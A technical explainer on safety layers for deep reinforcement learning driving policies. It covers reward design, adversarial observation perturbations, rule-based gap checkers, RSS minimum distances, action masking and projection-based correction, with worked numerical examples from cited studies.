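# Safety layers for deep reinforcement learning driving policies and their limits under adversarial perturbation

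## How a learned driving policy works and where safety layers are added

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts, a scoring rule assigns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Researchers use this method to produce driving policies, which are networks that turn a description of nearby traffic into a driving action for tasks such as merging onto a highway or crossing an intersection. Training raises the average reward over many drives but does not guarantee how the policy will behave on any single drive. Engineers therefore add safety layers, which are components outside the network that check, block or change its action while the car drives.

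### One decision step

Take a car turning left across oncoming traffic without a protecting signal. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated this manoeuvre in the traffic simulator SUMO. At every step the policy receives an observation, which contains the car's own speed and heading and, for each of the six nearest vehicles (front, rear and the four diagonals), its relative distance, direction and velocity. That makes twenty numbers if each quantity takes one entry. The network turns them into an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². The simulator moves all the vehicles forward and returns a new observation along with the reward

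$$r = \frac{v}{v_{\max}} - c,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{\max}$ is 15 m/s, and $c$ is 1 if the car collides and 0 otherwise. A car at 12 m/s earns 0.8 for the step, or −0.2 if it hits something. The loop then repeats, for at most 30 steps.

A lane change runs through the same loop, but the action often comes from a short list. In the merging task in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016), the policy picks "go", "stay" or "push" (edge onto the lane marking), and then whether to speed up, slow down or hold speed. A safety layer can check each option on such a list and remove the dangerous ones, but for a continuous action such as acceleration, it has to compute a permitted range or a safe substitute.

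The usual mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, write as

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, R, p, \gamma).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the road, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $R$ the reward function, $p(s'|s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted return,

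$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

Fan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward 30 steps away counts about 74% as much as an immediate one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the traffic the car might meet.

The model simplifies driving in two ways. First, it assumes the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that this holds in traffic, because other road users may not behave that way. Second, it assumes that the policy acts on the true state, whereas a real policy has only its observation. The two can differ simply because sensors are imprecise, as *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) points out, and an attacker can deliberately increase the difference.

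### Why a collision penalty is no guarantee

The collision penalty in the reward above may not be enough to make a policy drive safely. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined published reward functions by comparing a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher score. None of the nine required safer driving than a rough estimate of how safely a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American drives.

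The left-turn reward fails the same comparison, because a car that averages 13 m/s for 15 steps and then crashes collects 13 − 1 = 12 points, while a stationary car collects none. A policy trained on this reward can still learn to avoid collisions, since a crash that ends the episode forfeits all later reward. Two of the three standard algorithms that Fan and colleagues trained did complete the turn without collisions in clean tests (tests with accurate observations), but they avoided collisions because doing so happened to earn more reward. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 10 points for reaching the destination and −5 for a collision. With those two terms alone, a policy that crashed on nearly two thirds of its trips and completed the rest would outscore one that stayed parked, and the further rewards for speed and progress increase the advantage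 of driving.

Designers choose the collision penalty by hand, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If the penalty applies only on contact, a near miss receives the same score as passing at a wide distance. Some designers add a penalty term that grows as the time to collision shrinks.

If the penalty for crashing is very large, the best behaviour available early in training may be not to move at all, because the car still crashes often. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found another problem with large penalties that better tuning does not remove.

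Suppose a trip ends in an accident with probability $p$ and then has return $-r$, while every other trip has a return between −1 and 1. Accidents shift the expected return by $-pr$. If that product is tiny, a reckless policy that completes a few more overtakes comes out ahead, so $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$. The variance of the return, however, satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \;\ge\; pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \;\approx\; pr^2.$$

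In their example, $p = 10^{-9}$, or one accident in a billion trips. With a penalty of $r = 10^{10}$, ten times $1/p$, accidents lower the expected return by 10, which outweighs the difference of at most 2 between ordinary trips. But the variance is then about $10^{-9} \times 10^{20} = 10^{11}$, and the standard deviation about 316,000. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 1 would take about $10^{11}$ trips. Training needs the gradient of that average (the direction in which to adjust the network), which is even harder to estimate. A smaller penalty would reduce the variance, but the data would still contain only one accident per billion trips on average.

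This argument assumes that dangerous situations are as rare in training as they are on the road, but a simulator can stage them far more often. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, show more generally that if safety-critical events make up a fraction $\rho$ of the data, the ordinary gradient estimate has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of an estimate built from those events alone. For $\rho = 10^{-6}$, that is a factor of a million. Their theorem assumes that uneventful driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, and that the size of the gradient does not depend on whether an event is critical. Concentrating on critical events therefore helps a great deal, if those events can be identified. Crashes alone may not be enough. In an earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) observe that the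 data should also include near misses. Learning can thus reduce accidents, but a large penalty in the reward does not certify an accident rate of one in a billion.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety constraints belong outside the learned part of a driving policy. In their design, the learned part outputs "desires", such as a target speed, a lane position and which cars to let through. A planner that is not learned then looks for the trajectory that best fits those desires while staying on the road and away from the predicted positions of other vehicles. They write that this always ensures functional safety, which is too strong a claim unless the positions and predictions are correct. They describe their experiment, a merging scenario run on proprietary software, as a demonstration rather than a reproducible test.

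### Where safety can be added

A designer can intervene at four places in the decision loop.

The earliest place to add a safety constraint is the training objective. The designer limits the expected value of some harm, such as the number of collisions, and the algorithm maximises reward subject to that limit. After training, the constraint affects the car's driving only through the network's weights, because no component checks the car's actions against the limit.

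A safety layer can also restrict the actions available to the policy. An action mask does this by setting the probability of each unsafe manoeuvre to zero before the policy chooses. The mask needs a test for whether a manoeuvre is unsafe, which might be a minimum-distance rule such as RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety) or a short-term prediction of where the vehicles will be.

A layer can also alter an action after the policy has chosen it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark, compares masking with projection, which moves an unsafe action to a nearby safe one, and with replacement by a sampled safe action or a fail-safe manoeuvre. Some layers act during both training and driving. *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, describes one built on a barrier function, a function of the state that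 is non-negative when the car is safe. The layer adjusts throttle and brake commands in real time, and during training it also penalises the policy when its commands need adjusting.

The last place to add a safety layer is a fallback controller. In the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies to deep learning, an unverified high-performance controller runs alongside a simple safe one, and a monitor selects which of them steers. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) likens this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The backup can be very crude. In an aircraft ground-avoidance system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), it is a predefined roll and pull. Most of the difficulty is in the switching rule, which engineers must design afresh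 for each application. A monitor that switches too late leaves the backup in a situation it cannot recover from, while one that switches too early hardly ever lets the learned policy drive. In the traditional design, the backup also keeps control permanently after taking over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to hand control back and to retrain the network on what went wrong. Even a fallback that works perfectly may leave the car unable to finish its trip, because most runtime filters check for collisions and road boundaries but not for whether the trip can still succeed. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) aims to add that check.

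Masks, action corrections and fallback controllers act while the car drives, but a training constraint acts only during training. An experiment that attacks a policy trained under a constraint can therefore test only the network, because the constraint adds no checker to the car.

### Perturbed observations and the bound ε

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the observation, chosen to make the car act unsafely. In the left-turn study the policy receives $o' = o + \delta$ in place of the accurate observation $o$, subject to

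$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the largest change to any single entry, so the adversary may alter all twenty numbers by up to ε each. The road itself does not change. If an oncoming car is 30 m away and the adversary reports 33 m, the policy picks an acceleration suited to 33 m, but the car is still 30 m away. Zhang and colleagues model this by adding to the Markov decision process a set $B(s)$ of permitted false observations for each state $s$. The policy chooses its action from the false observation, and the next state follows from applying that action in the true state.

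Fan and colleagues used ε = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, and the largest of these cut the success rate of one standard policy from 100% to 1%. The bound applies to the numbers as the network receives them, and the study does not report how they were scaled, so readers cannot convert ε to a distance on the road. An ε of 0.05 permits an error of 5 m if distances are divided by 100 m before they reach the network, but only 5 cm if the network receives raw metres.

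Random sensor noise also makes observations wrong, but most random errors have little effect on the policy, while an adversary searches for errors that matter. Fan and colleagues tested noise separately, drawing it from a sphere of radius 0.05. If that radius is Euclidean, the noise was also smaller than the attack, because an adversary who moves each of twenty entries by 0.05 shifts the observation by a Euclidean distance of about 0.22. Resistance to this noise is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an attack with the same nominal ε.

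Changed vehicle dynamics are a different problem. With worn brakes or a heavier load, the observation stays accurate but the same action has a different effect, so $p(s'|s,a)$ changes in the formal model. Researchers study this case as the robust Markov decision process, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that papers on both problems use the phrase "robust reinforcement learning". Bad driving by others changes the true state. When a car cuts in, the gap shortens and accurate sensors report it, so a safety layer has the information it needs to respond. Under an adversarial perturbation, the gap may close while the observation still shows a safe distance.

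### Success rate and collision rate

Driving studies usually score a policy over a batch of simulated episodes. For the left turn, the success rate is the share of episodes in which the car reaches the target lane without a collision, and the collision rate is the share in which it collides. The two may not add up to 100%, because a car can also run out of time in the intersection. TD3, one of the standard algorithms, succeeded in 74.4% of clean episodes, collided in 22.3%, and did neither in the remaining 3.3%. A low collision rate may therefore come from a car that has stopped moving, and Fan and colleagues also report average speed.

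Their rates come from 200 episodes, which is plenty to detect a collapse under attack but too few to measure the accident rates that matter on public roads, where Liu and Feng put the fatality rate for human drivers at roughly one per $10^8$ miles. A policy that finishes 200 independent episodes without a collision could still have a true collision rate of 1.5% at the 95% confidence limit, or about one crash in every 67 left turns.

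## Rule-based safety checkers that block unsafe manoeuvres

The simplest safety layers check the surrounding traffic against a written rule, such as a minimum gap, before the car carries out a manoeuvre. Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a checker at Ford for a car on a simulated three-lane highway. They ran it during and after training, and found that their policy could not learn to drive without it.

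### Checking and replacing a proposed manoeuvre

The policy in this study receives 27 numbers. Twenty-four give the relative distances and velocities of the six nearest vehicles, and the other three give the car's own speed, lateral position and lateral velocity. The network uses these to estimate a value, $Q(s,a)$, for each of twelve manoeuvres, which combine four speed choices (accelerate, hold speed, brake, brake hard) with three lane choices (stay, left, right). The value is the discounted reward the car can expect if it performs manoeuvre $a$ in state $s$ and picks the best-rated manoeuvre from then on. Once a second, the policy proposes the manoeuvre with the highest value.

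Suppose it proposes to accelerate in its lane. The checker takes the gap $d$ to the car ahead and the closing speed $v$, and tests whether

$$d - T_{\min}\,v > d_{\min},$$

with $T_{\min}$ = 3 s and $d_{\min}$ = 15 m. In other words, if both cars kept their present speeds for three seconds, more than 15 m would have to remain between them. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap must exceed 30 m.

If the test fails and the car is faster than the one ahead, the checker replaces the proposed speed choice with one based on the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). The car brakes hard (4 m/s²) if that time is 2 s or less, brakes normally (2 m/s²) if it is between 2 and 3 s, and holds its speed if the time is longer. With a gap of 25 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, only 10 m would remain after three seconds, so the checker rejects the acceleration. The time to collision is 5 s,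 so the car holds its speed instead. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the time would be 2.5 s and the car would brake normally.

Lane changes must pass more tests. The checker blocks any move left from the leftmost lane or right from the rightmost. For other lane changes, the gap test must hold for the car ahead in the current lane and for the cars in front and behind in the target lane. A lane change takes five seconds and the checker repeats the test every second, so if a gap closes partway through, the car steers back.

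The checker also changes what the network learns. Early in training the algorithm picks most manoeuvres at random to discover their effects, and on a busy highway many of them would end the drive in a crash. With the checker in place, the car performs the substitute and the drive continues. The algorithm still uses the rejected manoeuvre, which it stores in a separate memory, the collision buffer, with the penalty for a collision. At each training step it draws examples from this buffer and from a buffer of safe transitions, and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

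$$y = \begin{cases} r_{\text{col}} & \text{if the example comes from the collision buffer,}\\ r + \gamma\,\hat{Q}(s',a^*) & \text{if the car performed } a \text{ without a crash.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{col}}$ is the collision penalty, $s'$ is the next state, $a^*$ is the manoeuvre the network rates highest in that state, and $\hat{Q}$ is a copy of the network that the algorithm updates less often. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The top line has no term for future reward because the algorithm treats a rejected manoeuvre as the end of the drive. The network therefore learns the checker's rule along with the real effects of its actions. If the rule rejects a harmless manoeuvre, the network still learns to rate it as a crash.

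Without the checker, training never produced a usable policy and always ended in collision. With it, the average reward settled at about −0.025 per decision (the best possible score is zero) after nearly 2,000 of the 10,000 training episodes. The trained car also drove faster on average than a rule-based controller, except in dense traffic, where changing lanes was neither safe nor useful.

These results show that the checker made learning possible, but they do not measure how safe the trained car is, because Nageshrao and colleagues report rewards and speeds rather than a collision rate. They also counted how often the checker intervened over 30,000 further episodes after training. The count stayed roughly level when they froze the network and fell when they let it keep learning from its rejected proposals, but it never reached zero. They suggest that the network may still make occasional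 errors, or that the fixed rules may be too rigid. Either way, the policy had not learned to satisfy the rules by itself, so an engineer could not simply remove the checker after training.

The gap test has a weakness because its formula includes the closing speed but not the speed of either car. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 16 m apart. The closing speed is zero, so the test passes. The front car then starts braking hard, at a constant 4 m/s². In the simulator's one-second steps, the gap test fails after the first second, but the time to collision is still 4 s, so the checker makes the following car hold its speed. As the rule is written, it would do so even if the policy had proposed to brake. The following car brakes hard a second later and hits the front car within four seconds of the first braking. Braking hard as soon as the gap test failed would only have delayed the impact.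 If both cars brake equally hard from 30 m/s but the following car starts one second later, it travels 30 m further than the front car, which is more than the 16 m gap.

### The RSS minimum distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) derived a minimum distance that allows for sudden braking. The distance is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules they developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye to express a driver's legal duty of care in formulas. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It is not meant to prevent every accident, because a car on a busy highway with vehicles on all sides cannot stop one of them from driving into it.

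For a car following another in the same direction, they consider the worst case that the rule has to survive. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then begins to brake. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap is larger than

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake},r}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{brake},f}} \,\right]_+ .$$

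The symbols have these meanings:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time.
- $a_{\text{brake},r}$ is the least deceleration that the rear car will apply once it brakes.
- $a_{\text{brake},f}$ is the greatest deceleration that the front car may apply.
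- $[x]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels before it stops.

Take a car at 15 m/s behind one at 10 m/s. Let the response time be 0.5 s, the acceleration during the response 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's braking 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.5 m in the response time at its present speed and another 0.25 m because it accelerates. It is then travelling at 16 m/s, and needs $16^2/8$ = 32 m to stop. The front car stops in $10^2/16$ = 6.25 m. The minimum gap is

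$$7.5 + 0.25 + 32 - 6.25 = 33.5\ \text{m}.$$

If the true gap is 32 m, it is 1.5 m shorter than the RSS formula requires, so a checker that uses the formula blocks acceleration. The test of Nageshrao and colleagues would allow acceleration, because 32 − 3 × 5 = 17 m, which is more than 15 m. The two rules differ much more at highway speed. For a car travelling at 35 m/s behind another at 30 m/s, the closing speed is still 5 m/s, so the test of Nageshrao and colleagues still requires 30 m, while the RSS formula with the same parameters requires 123.5 m.

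If the car holds its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, the minimum gap is 29.4 m. The current gap is 32 m, so the car can hold its speed for now. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, though, the gap falls below 29.4 m in about half a second, and the car then has to brake.

RSS handles this with a second rule, called the proper response. For the first $\rho$ seconds after the gap becomes too short, the rear car may drive in any way that keeps its acceleration at or below $a_{\text{accel}}$. It must then brake by at least $a_{\text{brake},r}$ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the one ahead. When a dangerous period begins, the gap is just large enough for the worst case, so the response ends without contact. The same argument then covers the next dangerous period.

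The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than $a_{\text{brake},f}$ and does not reverse. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 5 m, and a rear car that began exactly 33.5 m behind could need 1.25 m more than it has. Assuming a higher value covers more cases but lengthens every required gap. At the extreme, the formula treats each car ahead as already stationary. That raises the minimum gap from 33.5 to 39.75 m in the first example and from 123.5 to about 180 m at highway speed, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values, since they define what one driver may assume about another.

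### Masking manoeuvres before the policy chooses

Nageshrao's checker corrects the policy's choice afterwards, whereas an action mask removes unsafe manoeuvres before the policy chooses. With a network that estimates values, the agent takes the permitted manoeuvre with the highest value. *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an early use of this technique for lane changes, under the name Q-masking. In *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (2018), Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues combined formal verification of each lane change with a value network that receives only 13 features. Their agent learned its task without causing collisions and outperformed a complex rule-based agent.

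He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a mask from RSS distances. Their policy chooses among five manoeuvres: change lane to the right, change lane to the left, hold speed, accelerate at 1.47 m/s², and decelerate at 2 m/s². The network gives each manoeuvre a score $z_i$, and the mask adds a number $m_i$, which is zero for a permitted manoeuvre and minus infinity for a forbidden one. The softmax function then turns the sums into probabilities:

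$$\pi_s(a_i) = \frac{e^{z_i + m_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{z_j + m_j}}.$$

Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, the car can never select a forbidden manoeuvre, and the probabilities of the others keep their relative proportions. Suppose the network alone would accelerate with probability 50%, hold speed with 20%, decelerate with 15%, change to the left lane with 10%, and change to the right lane with 5%. If the mask removes acceleration, the other four probabilities double to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

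The mask removes acceleration if the car ahead is at or inside the minimum distance, and deceleration if the car behind is. It removes a lane change to either side if the front or rear vehicle in that lane is too close. For lane changes, He and colleagues treat the car as if it moved sideways instantaneously, but they multiply the minimum distance by a factor greater than one because gaps can shrink during a real lane change. A mask for heavy trucks in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) accounts for this delay more directly by testing the gap to the leading vehicle in the target lane for the whole manoeuvre.

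The minimum distance in the mask comes from a later version of RSS that limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, for the sake of comfort. The rear car builds up its braking gradually, at jerk $j$, until it reaches deceleration $a_{\text{brake},r}$ after a time $T$. If the car starts with acceleration $a_r$, the distance is

$$v_r T + \tfrac{1}{2}a_r T^2 - \tfrac{1}{6} jT^3 + \frac{(v_r + a_r T - \tfrac{1}{2}jT^2)^2}{2a_{\text{brake},r}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{brake},f}}$$

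whenever this is positive. The formula contains no separate response time. In the earlier example, with an assumed jerk of 8 m/s³ and a car that is holding its speed, braking takes 0.5 s to build up and the minimum distance is 25.6 m. At a gap of 32 m, this mask would permit the acceleration that the original formula blocks. Two masks that both use "RSS" may therefore allow different manoeuvres in the same traffic.

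The mask also leaves out the proper response. It removes acceleration when the car ahead is too close, but it never removes "hold speed" or makes the car brake. A car holding 15 m/s behind one at 10 m/s would close a 32 m gap in 6.4 s and crash without choosing a forbidden manoeuvre. Whether it brakes in time depends on what the policy has learned. The proof of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore does not apply to the mask, even though the mask uses their distance. The proof also requires that the car can brake as hard as the formula assumes, which is 4 m/s² in the example. The policy's only braking manoeuvre is 2 m/s², and at that rate the original RSS formula would require 65.5 m instead of 33.5 m. He and colleagues write that the mask guarantees collision safety, but they also list theoretical guarantees of robustness and safety as future work.

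The mask and the policy together did well in tests without attacks. He and colleagues trained five agents with different random seeds in SUMO, in medium-density traffic, and tested each one for 100 episodes, including in lighter and heavier traffic. The agents caused no collisions in these 500 episodes, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.6% per episode. In heavy traffic, their average return was 13.8% to 78.6% higher than that of four unmasked learning algorithms. The agents also completed every merge from an on-ramp, a task they had not trained on. They drove about 32% to 63% faster there than the other algorithms, so the mask evidently did not force them to drive very slowly. He and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a small wheeled robot. Every method kept a straight course in the tests without attacks, but the laboratory floor was empty, so the mask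 had no vehicles to measure.

It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the mask, because He and colleagues introduced it together with a new form of adversarial training, in which an adversary perturbs both the observations and how the driving environment responds. None of the comparisons in the article's main text removes the mask alone or adds it to a policy with ordinary training. The closest comparison is with an earlier algorithm that also trains against perturbed observations. The new agents beat its return by only 2.0% in medium traffic and by 13.8% in heavy traffic, but the two algorithms differ in more than the mask. The best evidence for the mask's effect comes from the training runs, where the new agents had far fewer collisions than those trained with the other algorithms. He and colleagues attribute this to the mask, which is reasonable because it blocks many dangerous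 manoeuvres before the policy has learned anything. Their tests under attack, in which the new agents again had no collisions, also do not separate the effect of the mask from that of the adversarial training.

### Manoeuvres that the rules leave out

A rule protects the car only in situations its author foresaw. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly in the driving simulator CARLA. Every checker received accurate inputs because the positions and speeds of all vehicles were read straight from the simulator.

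One of their baselines reproduces the check of Mirchevska and colleagues. It goes through the manoeuvres in descending order of value and performs the first one that satisfies a minimum-distance rule, which has the same effect as a mask. In ordinary two-lane traffic, this agent completed 100% of its test drives without a collision, against 8.6% for the same kind of network without a check. The unchecked network is a weak comparison, because it also crashed in practically every training episode. Two of the three standard algorithms that Fan and colleagues trained on the left turn learned to avoid collisions without a checker. The 91-percentage-point difference therefore measures how much a checker helps a policy that has learned very little about safety, and a checker would help a better policy less.

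Yan and colleagues then made some neighbouring cars force their way into another lane whenever the agent's car came within a certain distance. They call this traffic adversarial, although they did not perturb the agent's observations. With the safety checker, the agent completed only 38.0% of its drives without a collision.

Part of the problem was that the rule assigned each vehicle to a single lane, even when the vehicle was crossing the line and its body was in both. Yan and colleagues changed the rule to count a vehicle near the line as occupying both lanes. They also revised how the car chooses the direction of a lane change and when it abandons one. The collision-free share rose to 87.5%, but because they made these changes together, the results do not show how much the lane-line rule contributed.

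Their own system adds a new reward and a sequence of networks to these revised rules. One network proposes a manoeuvre, and if a table of safe actions rejects it, another network chooses from those that remain. With these cars cutting in, the system completed 92.9% of drives without a collision. That figure fell to 37.7% when only the revised rules were removed, and to 38.8% when only the sequence of networks that applies the safety table was removed. In this traffic, checking manoeuvres against the older rules therefore worked no better than not checking them. On a road with more than two lanes, the full system had no collisions in ordinary traffic and a collision rate of 13.4% when neighbouring cars forced their way in.

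Better rules can cover more manoeuvres, but each one still assumes something about what other drivers will do. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, surveyed safety layers for learned driving policies and found that many assume fixed behaviour or predict only the most likely behaviour. The guarantee no longer applies if a driver does something else. One surveyed design assumes that braking is always safe at an intersection, which is false for a car that stops in the path of crossing traffic. The RSS distance above also assumes that both cars are moving in the same direction, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues needed a separate formula for cars that approach each other.

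### Over-caution and blocked manoeuvres

A rule-based checker can also be too strict and block safe manoeuvres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a rule that permits a lane change only if no other driver would have to adjust. In dense traffic, such a gap may never appear, and the car holds up everyone behind it while it waits.

Collision rates alone do not reveal this problem. In the highway-exit task of Yan and colleagues, the agent with the check from Mirchevska and colleagues avoided collisions in 99.7% of drives but took the exit in only 42.3%. Yan and colleagues' own system took the exit in 80.2% of drives, with no collisions. Another baseline, which handed control to a rule-based expert whenever the policy's action looked unsafe, avoided collisions in 97.8% of drives but took the exit in only 0.1%. The expert was a car-following controller, which only adjusts speed.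 This probably explains the missed exits. However, the network without any check never took the exit, so checking is not the only reason for missed exits.

Sometimes the rules block almost every manoeuvre, and the three designs described above then behave quite differently. The following table assumes that both neighbouring lanes are occupied and that "too close" is defined by each design's own rule.

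| Situation in the car's own lane | Nageshrao's checker | RSS mask | Yan's safety table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead too close, car behind at a safe distance | Hold speed, brake or brake hard, depending on the time to collision | Hold speed or decelerate | Decelerate only |
| Car behind too close, car ahead at a safe distance | Any speed choice | Hold speed or accelerate | Hold speed or accelerate |
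| Cars ahead and behind both too close | Hold speed, brake or brake hard, depending on the time to collision | Hold speed only | Hold speed only |

In the top row, Yan's table corrects one omission in the RSS mask by forcing the car to slow down when the way behind is clear. In the bottom row, both designs forbid the car to brake even though it is too close to the car ahead. With the jerk limit assumed above, the RSS mask sets a minimum distance of 25.6 m for a car at 15 m/s behind one at 10 m/s. If the gap is 25 m and another driver follows closely behind, the car may only hold its speed, and it reaches the car ahead in 5 s unless one of the other vehicles makes room.

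Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned against this kind of conflict. RSS makes the rear car responsible for the gap. If the front car also had to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind, they explain, it could be required to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the one ahead. A mask that removes deceleration creates a milder form of the same contradiction. It is meant to prevent a rear-end collision, which the following driver may still be able to avoid by braking, but it also prevents the car from braking for a stationary obstacle ahead. Nageshrao's checker avoids the contradiction by ignoring the car behind when it chooses a speed. This was harmless in its own tests because Nageshrao and colleagues assumed that simulated drivers never hit the car in front.

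When every other manoeuvre is blocked, both the RSS mask and Yan's table fall back on "hold speed" without testing whether it is safe. Yan's table does this even though it forbids holding speed when the car ahead is too close and the way behind is clear. Other designs hand control to a separate controller. The lane-change mask in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, switches to adaptive cruise control when no safe manoeuvre is left. Cruise control can at least brake for the car ahead, but it prevents a collision only if it takes over while there is still enough road to stop.

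## Layers that correct continuous acceleration and steering commands

For continuous commands such as acceleration and steering, a safety layer can use projection, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. If the policy proposes the command $a_0$ in state $s$, the car performs

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|a-a_0\|^2 \quad\text{such that } a \text{ is safe in } s.$$

A safe command passes through unchanged, because the nearest safe command is the command itself. When a command contains both acceleration and steering, which safe command is nearest also depends on how the designer weighs one against the other. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) treats a change of 1 m/s² in acceleration as equal to a change of about 0.32 rad/s in steering rate.

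The harder part is defining "safe" so that a computer can solve the problem many times a second. The definition can come from data or from the vehicle's equations of motion.

### A safety condition learned from data

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, start from a measurable quantity $c(s)$ that must stay at or below a limit $C$. It could be the temperature in a data centre or, with the sign reversed, the distance to an obstacle. Before reinforcement learning begins, they train a small network $g$ to predict the quantity one step ahead:

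$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a.$$

The network can depend on the state in a complicated way, but the prediction is linear in the action. The safety problem then becomes a quadratic program, which means that it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints:

$$\min_{a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|a-a_0\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a \le C.$$

If the proposal $a_0$ breaks the constraint, the nearest permitted action lies on the boundary, where $c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a = C$. The shortest way to that boundary runs straight against $g$, so the solution has the form $a^* = a_0 - \lambda g(s)$. Putting this into the boundary equation gives

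$$\lambda = \left[\frac{g(s)^{\top}a_0 + c(s) - C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right]_+ .$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposal would exceed the limit. Suppose the proposed acceleration and steering values are $a_0 = (1.0, 0.4)$, with $g = (0.3, 0.1)$ and a predicted excess of 0.2. Then $\lambda = 0.2/(0.09+0.01) = 2$, and the corrected command is $(0.4, 0.2)$. The correction changes acceleration more than steering because the safety quantity is more sensitive to acceleration.

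With several constraints, the layer calculates a $\lambda$ for each and applies only the correction with the largest $\lambda$. Dalal and colleagues prove that this solves the quadratic program exactly if a solution exists and at most one constraint is active (restricts the solution). The calculation takes a few lines of code. Dalal and colleagues also tried a network that receives the state and the action together, which can represent non-linear effects. It corrected unsafe actions too, but each decision required a slow gradient descent search that could stop at a local minimum. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a similar search, in which the layer repeatedly adjusts the action to reduce a learned cost.

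Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four tasks, none of which involved driving. In two, a ball chased a target inside an interval or a cube, and in the other two, a spaceship flew between walls to a target. An episode ended as soon as the ball or the ship crossed a boundary. The researchers trained the same learning algorithm without protection, with a penalty near the boundaries, and with the safety layer. With the layer, no run violated a constraint in any task, across ten random seeds per task. With the penalty, a significant share of episodes ended in violations however wide they made the penalised zone. In the spaceship tasks, only the algorithm with the layer learned to reach the target.

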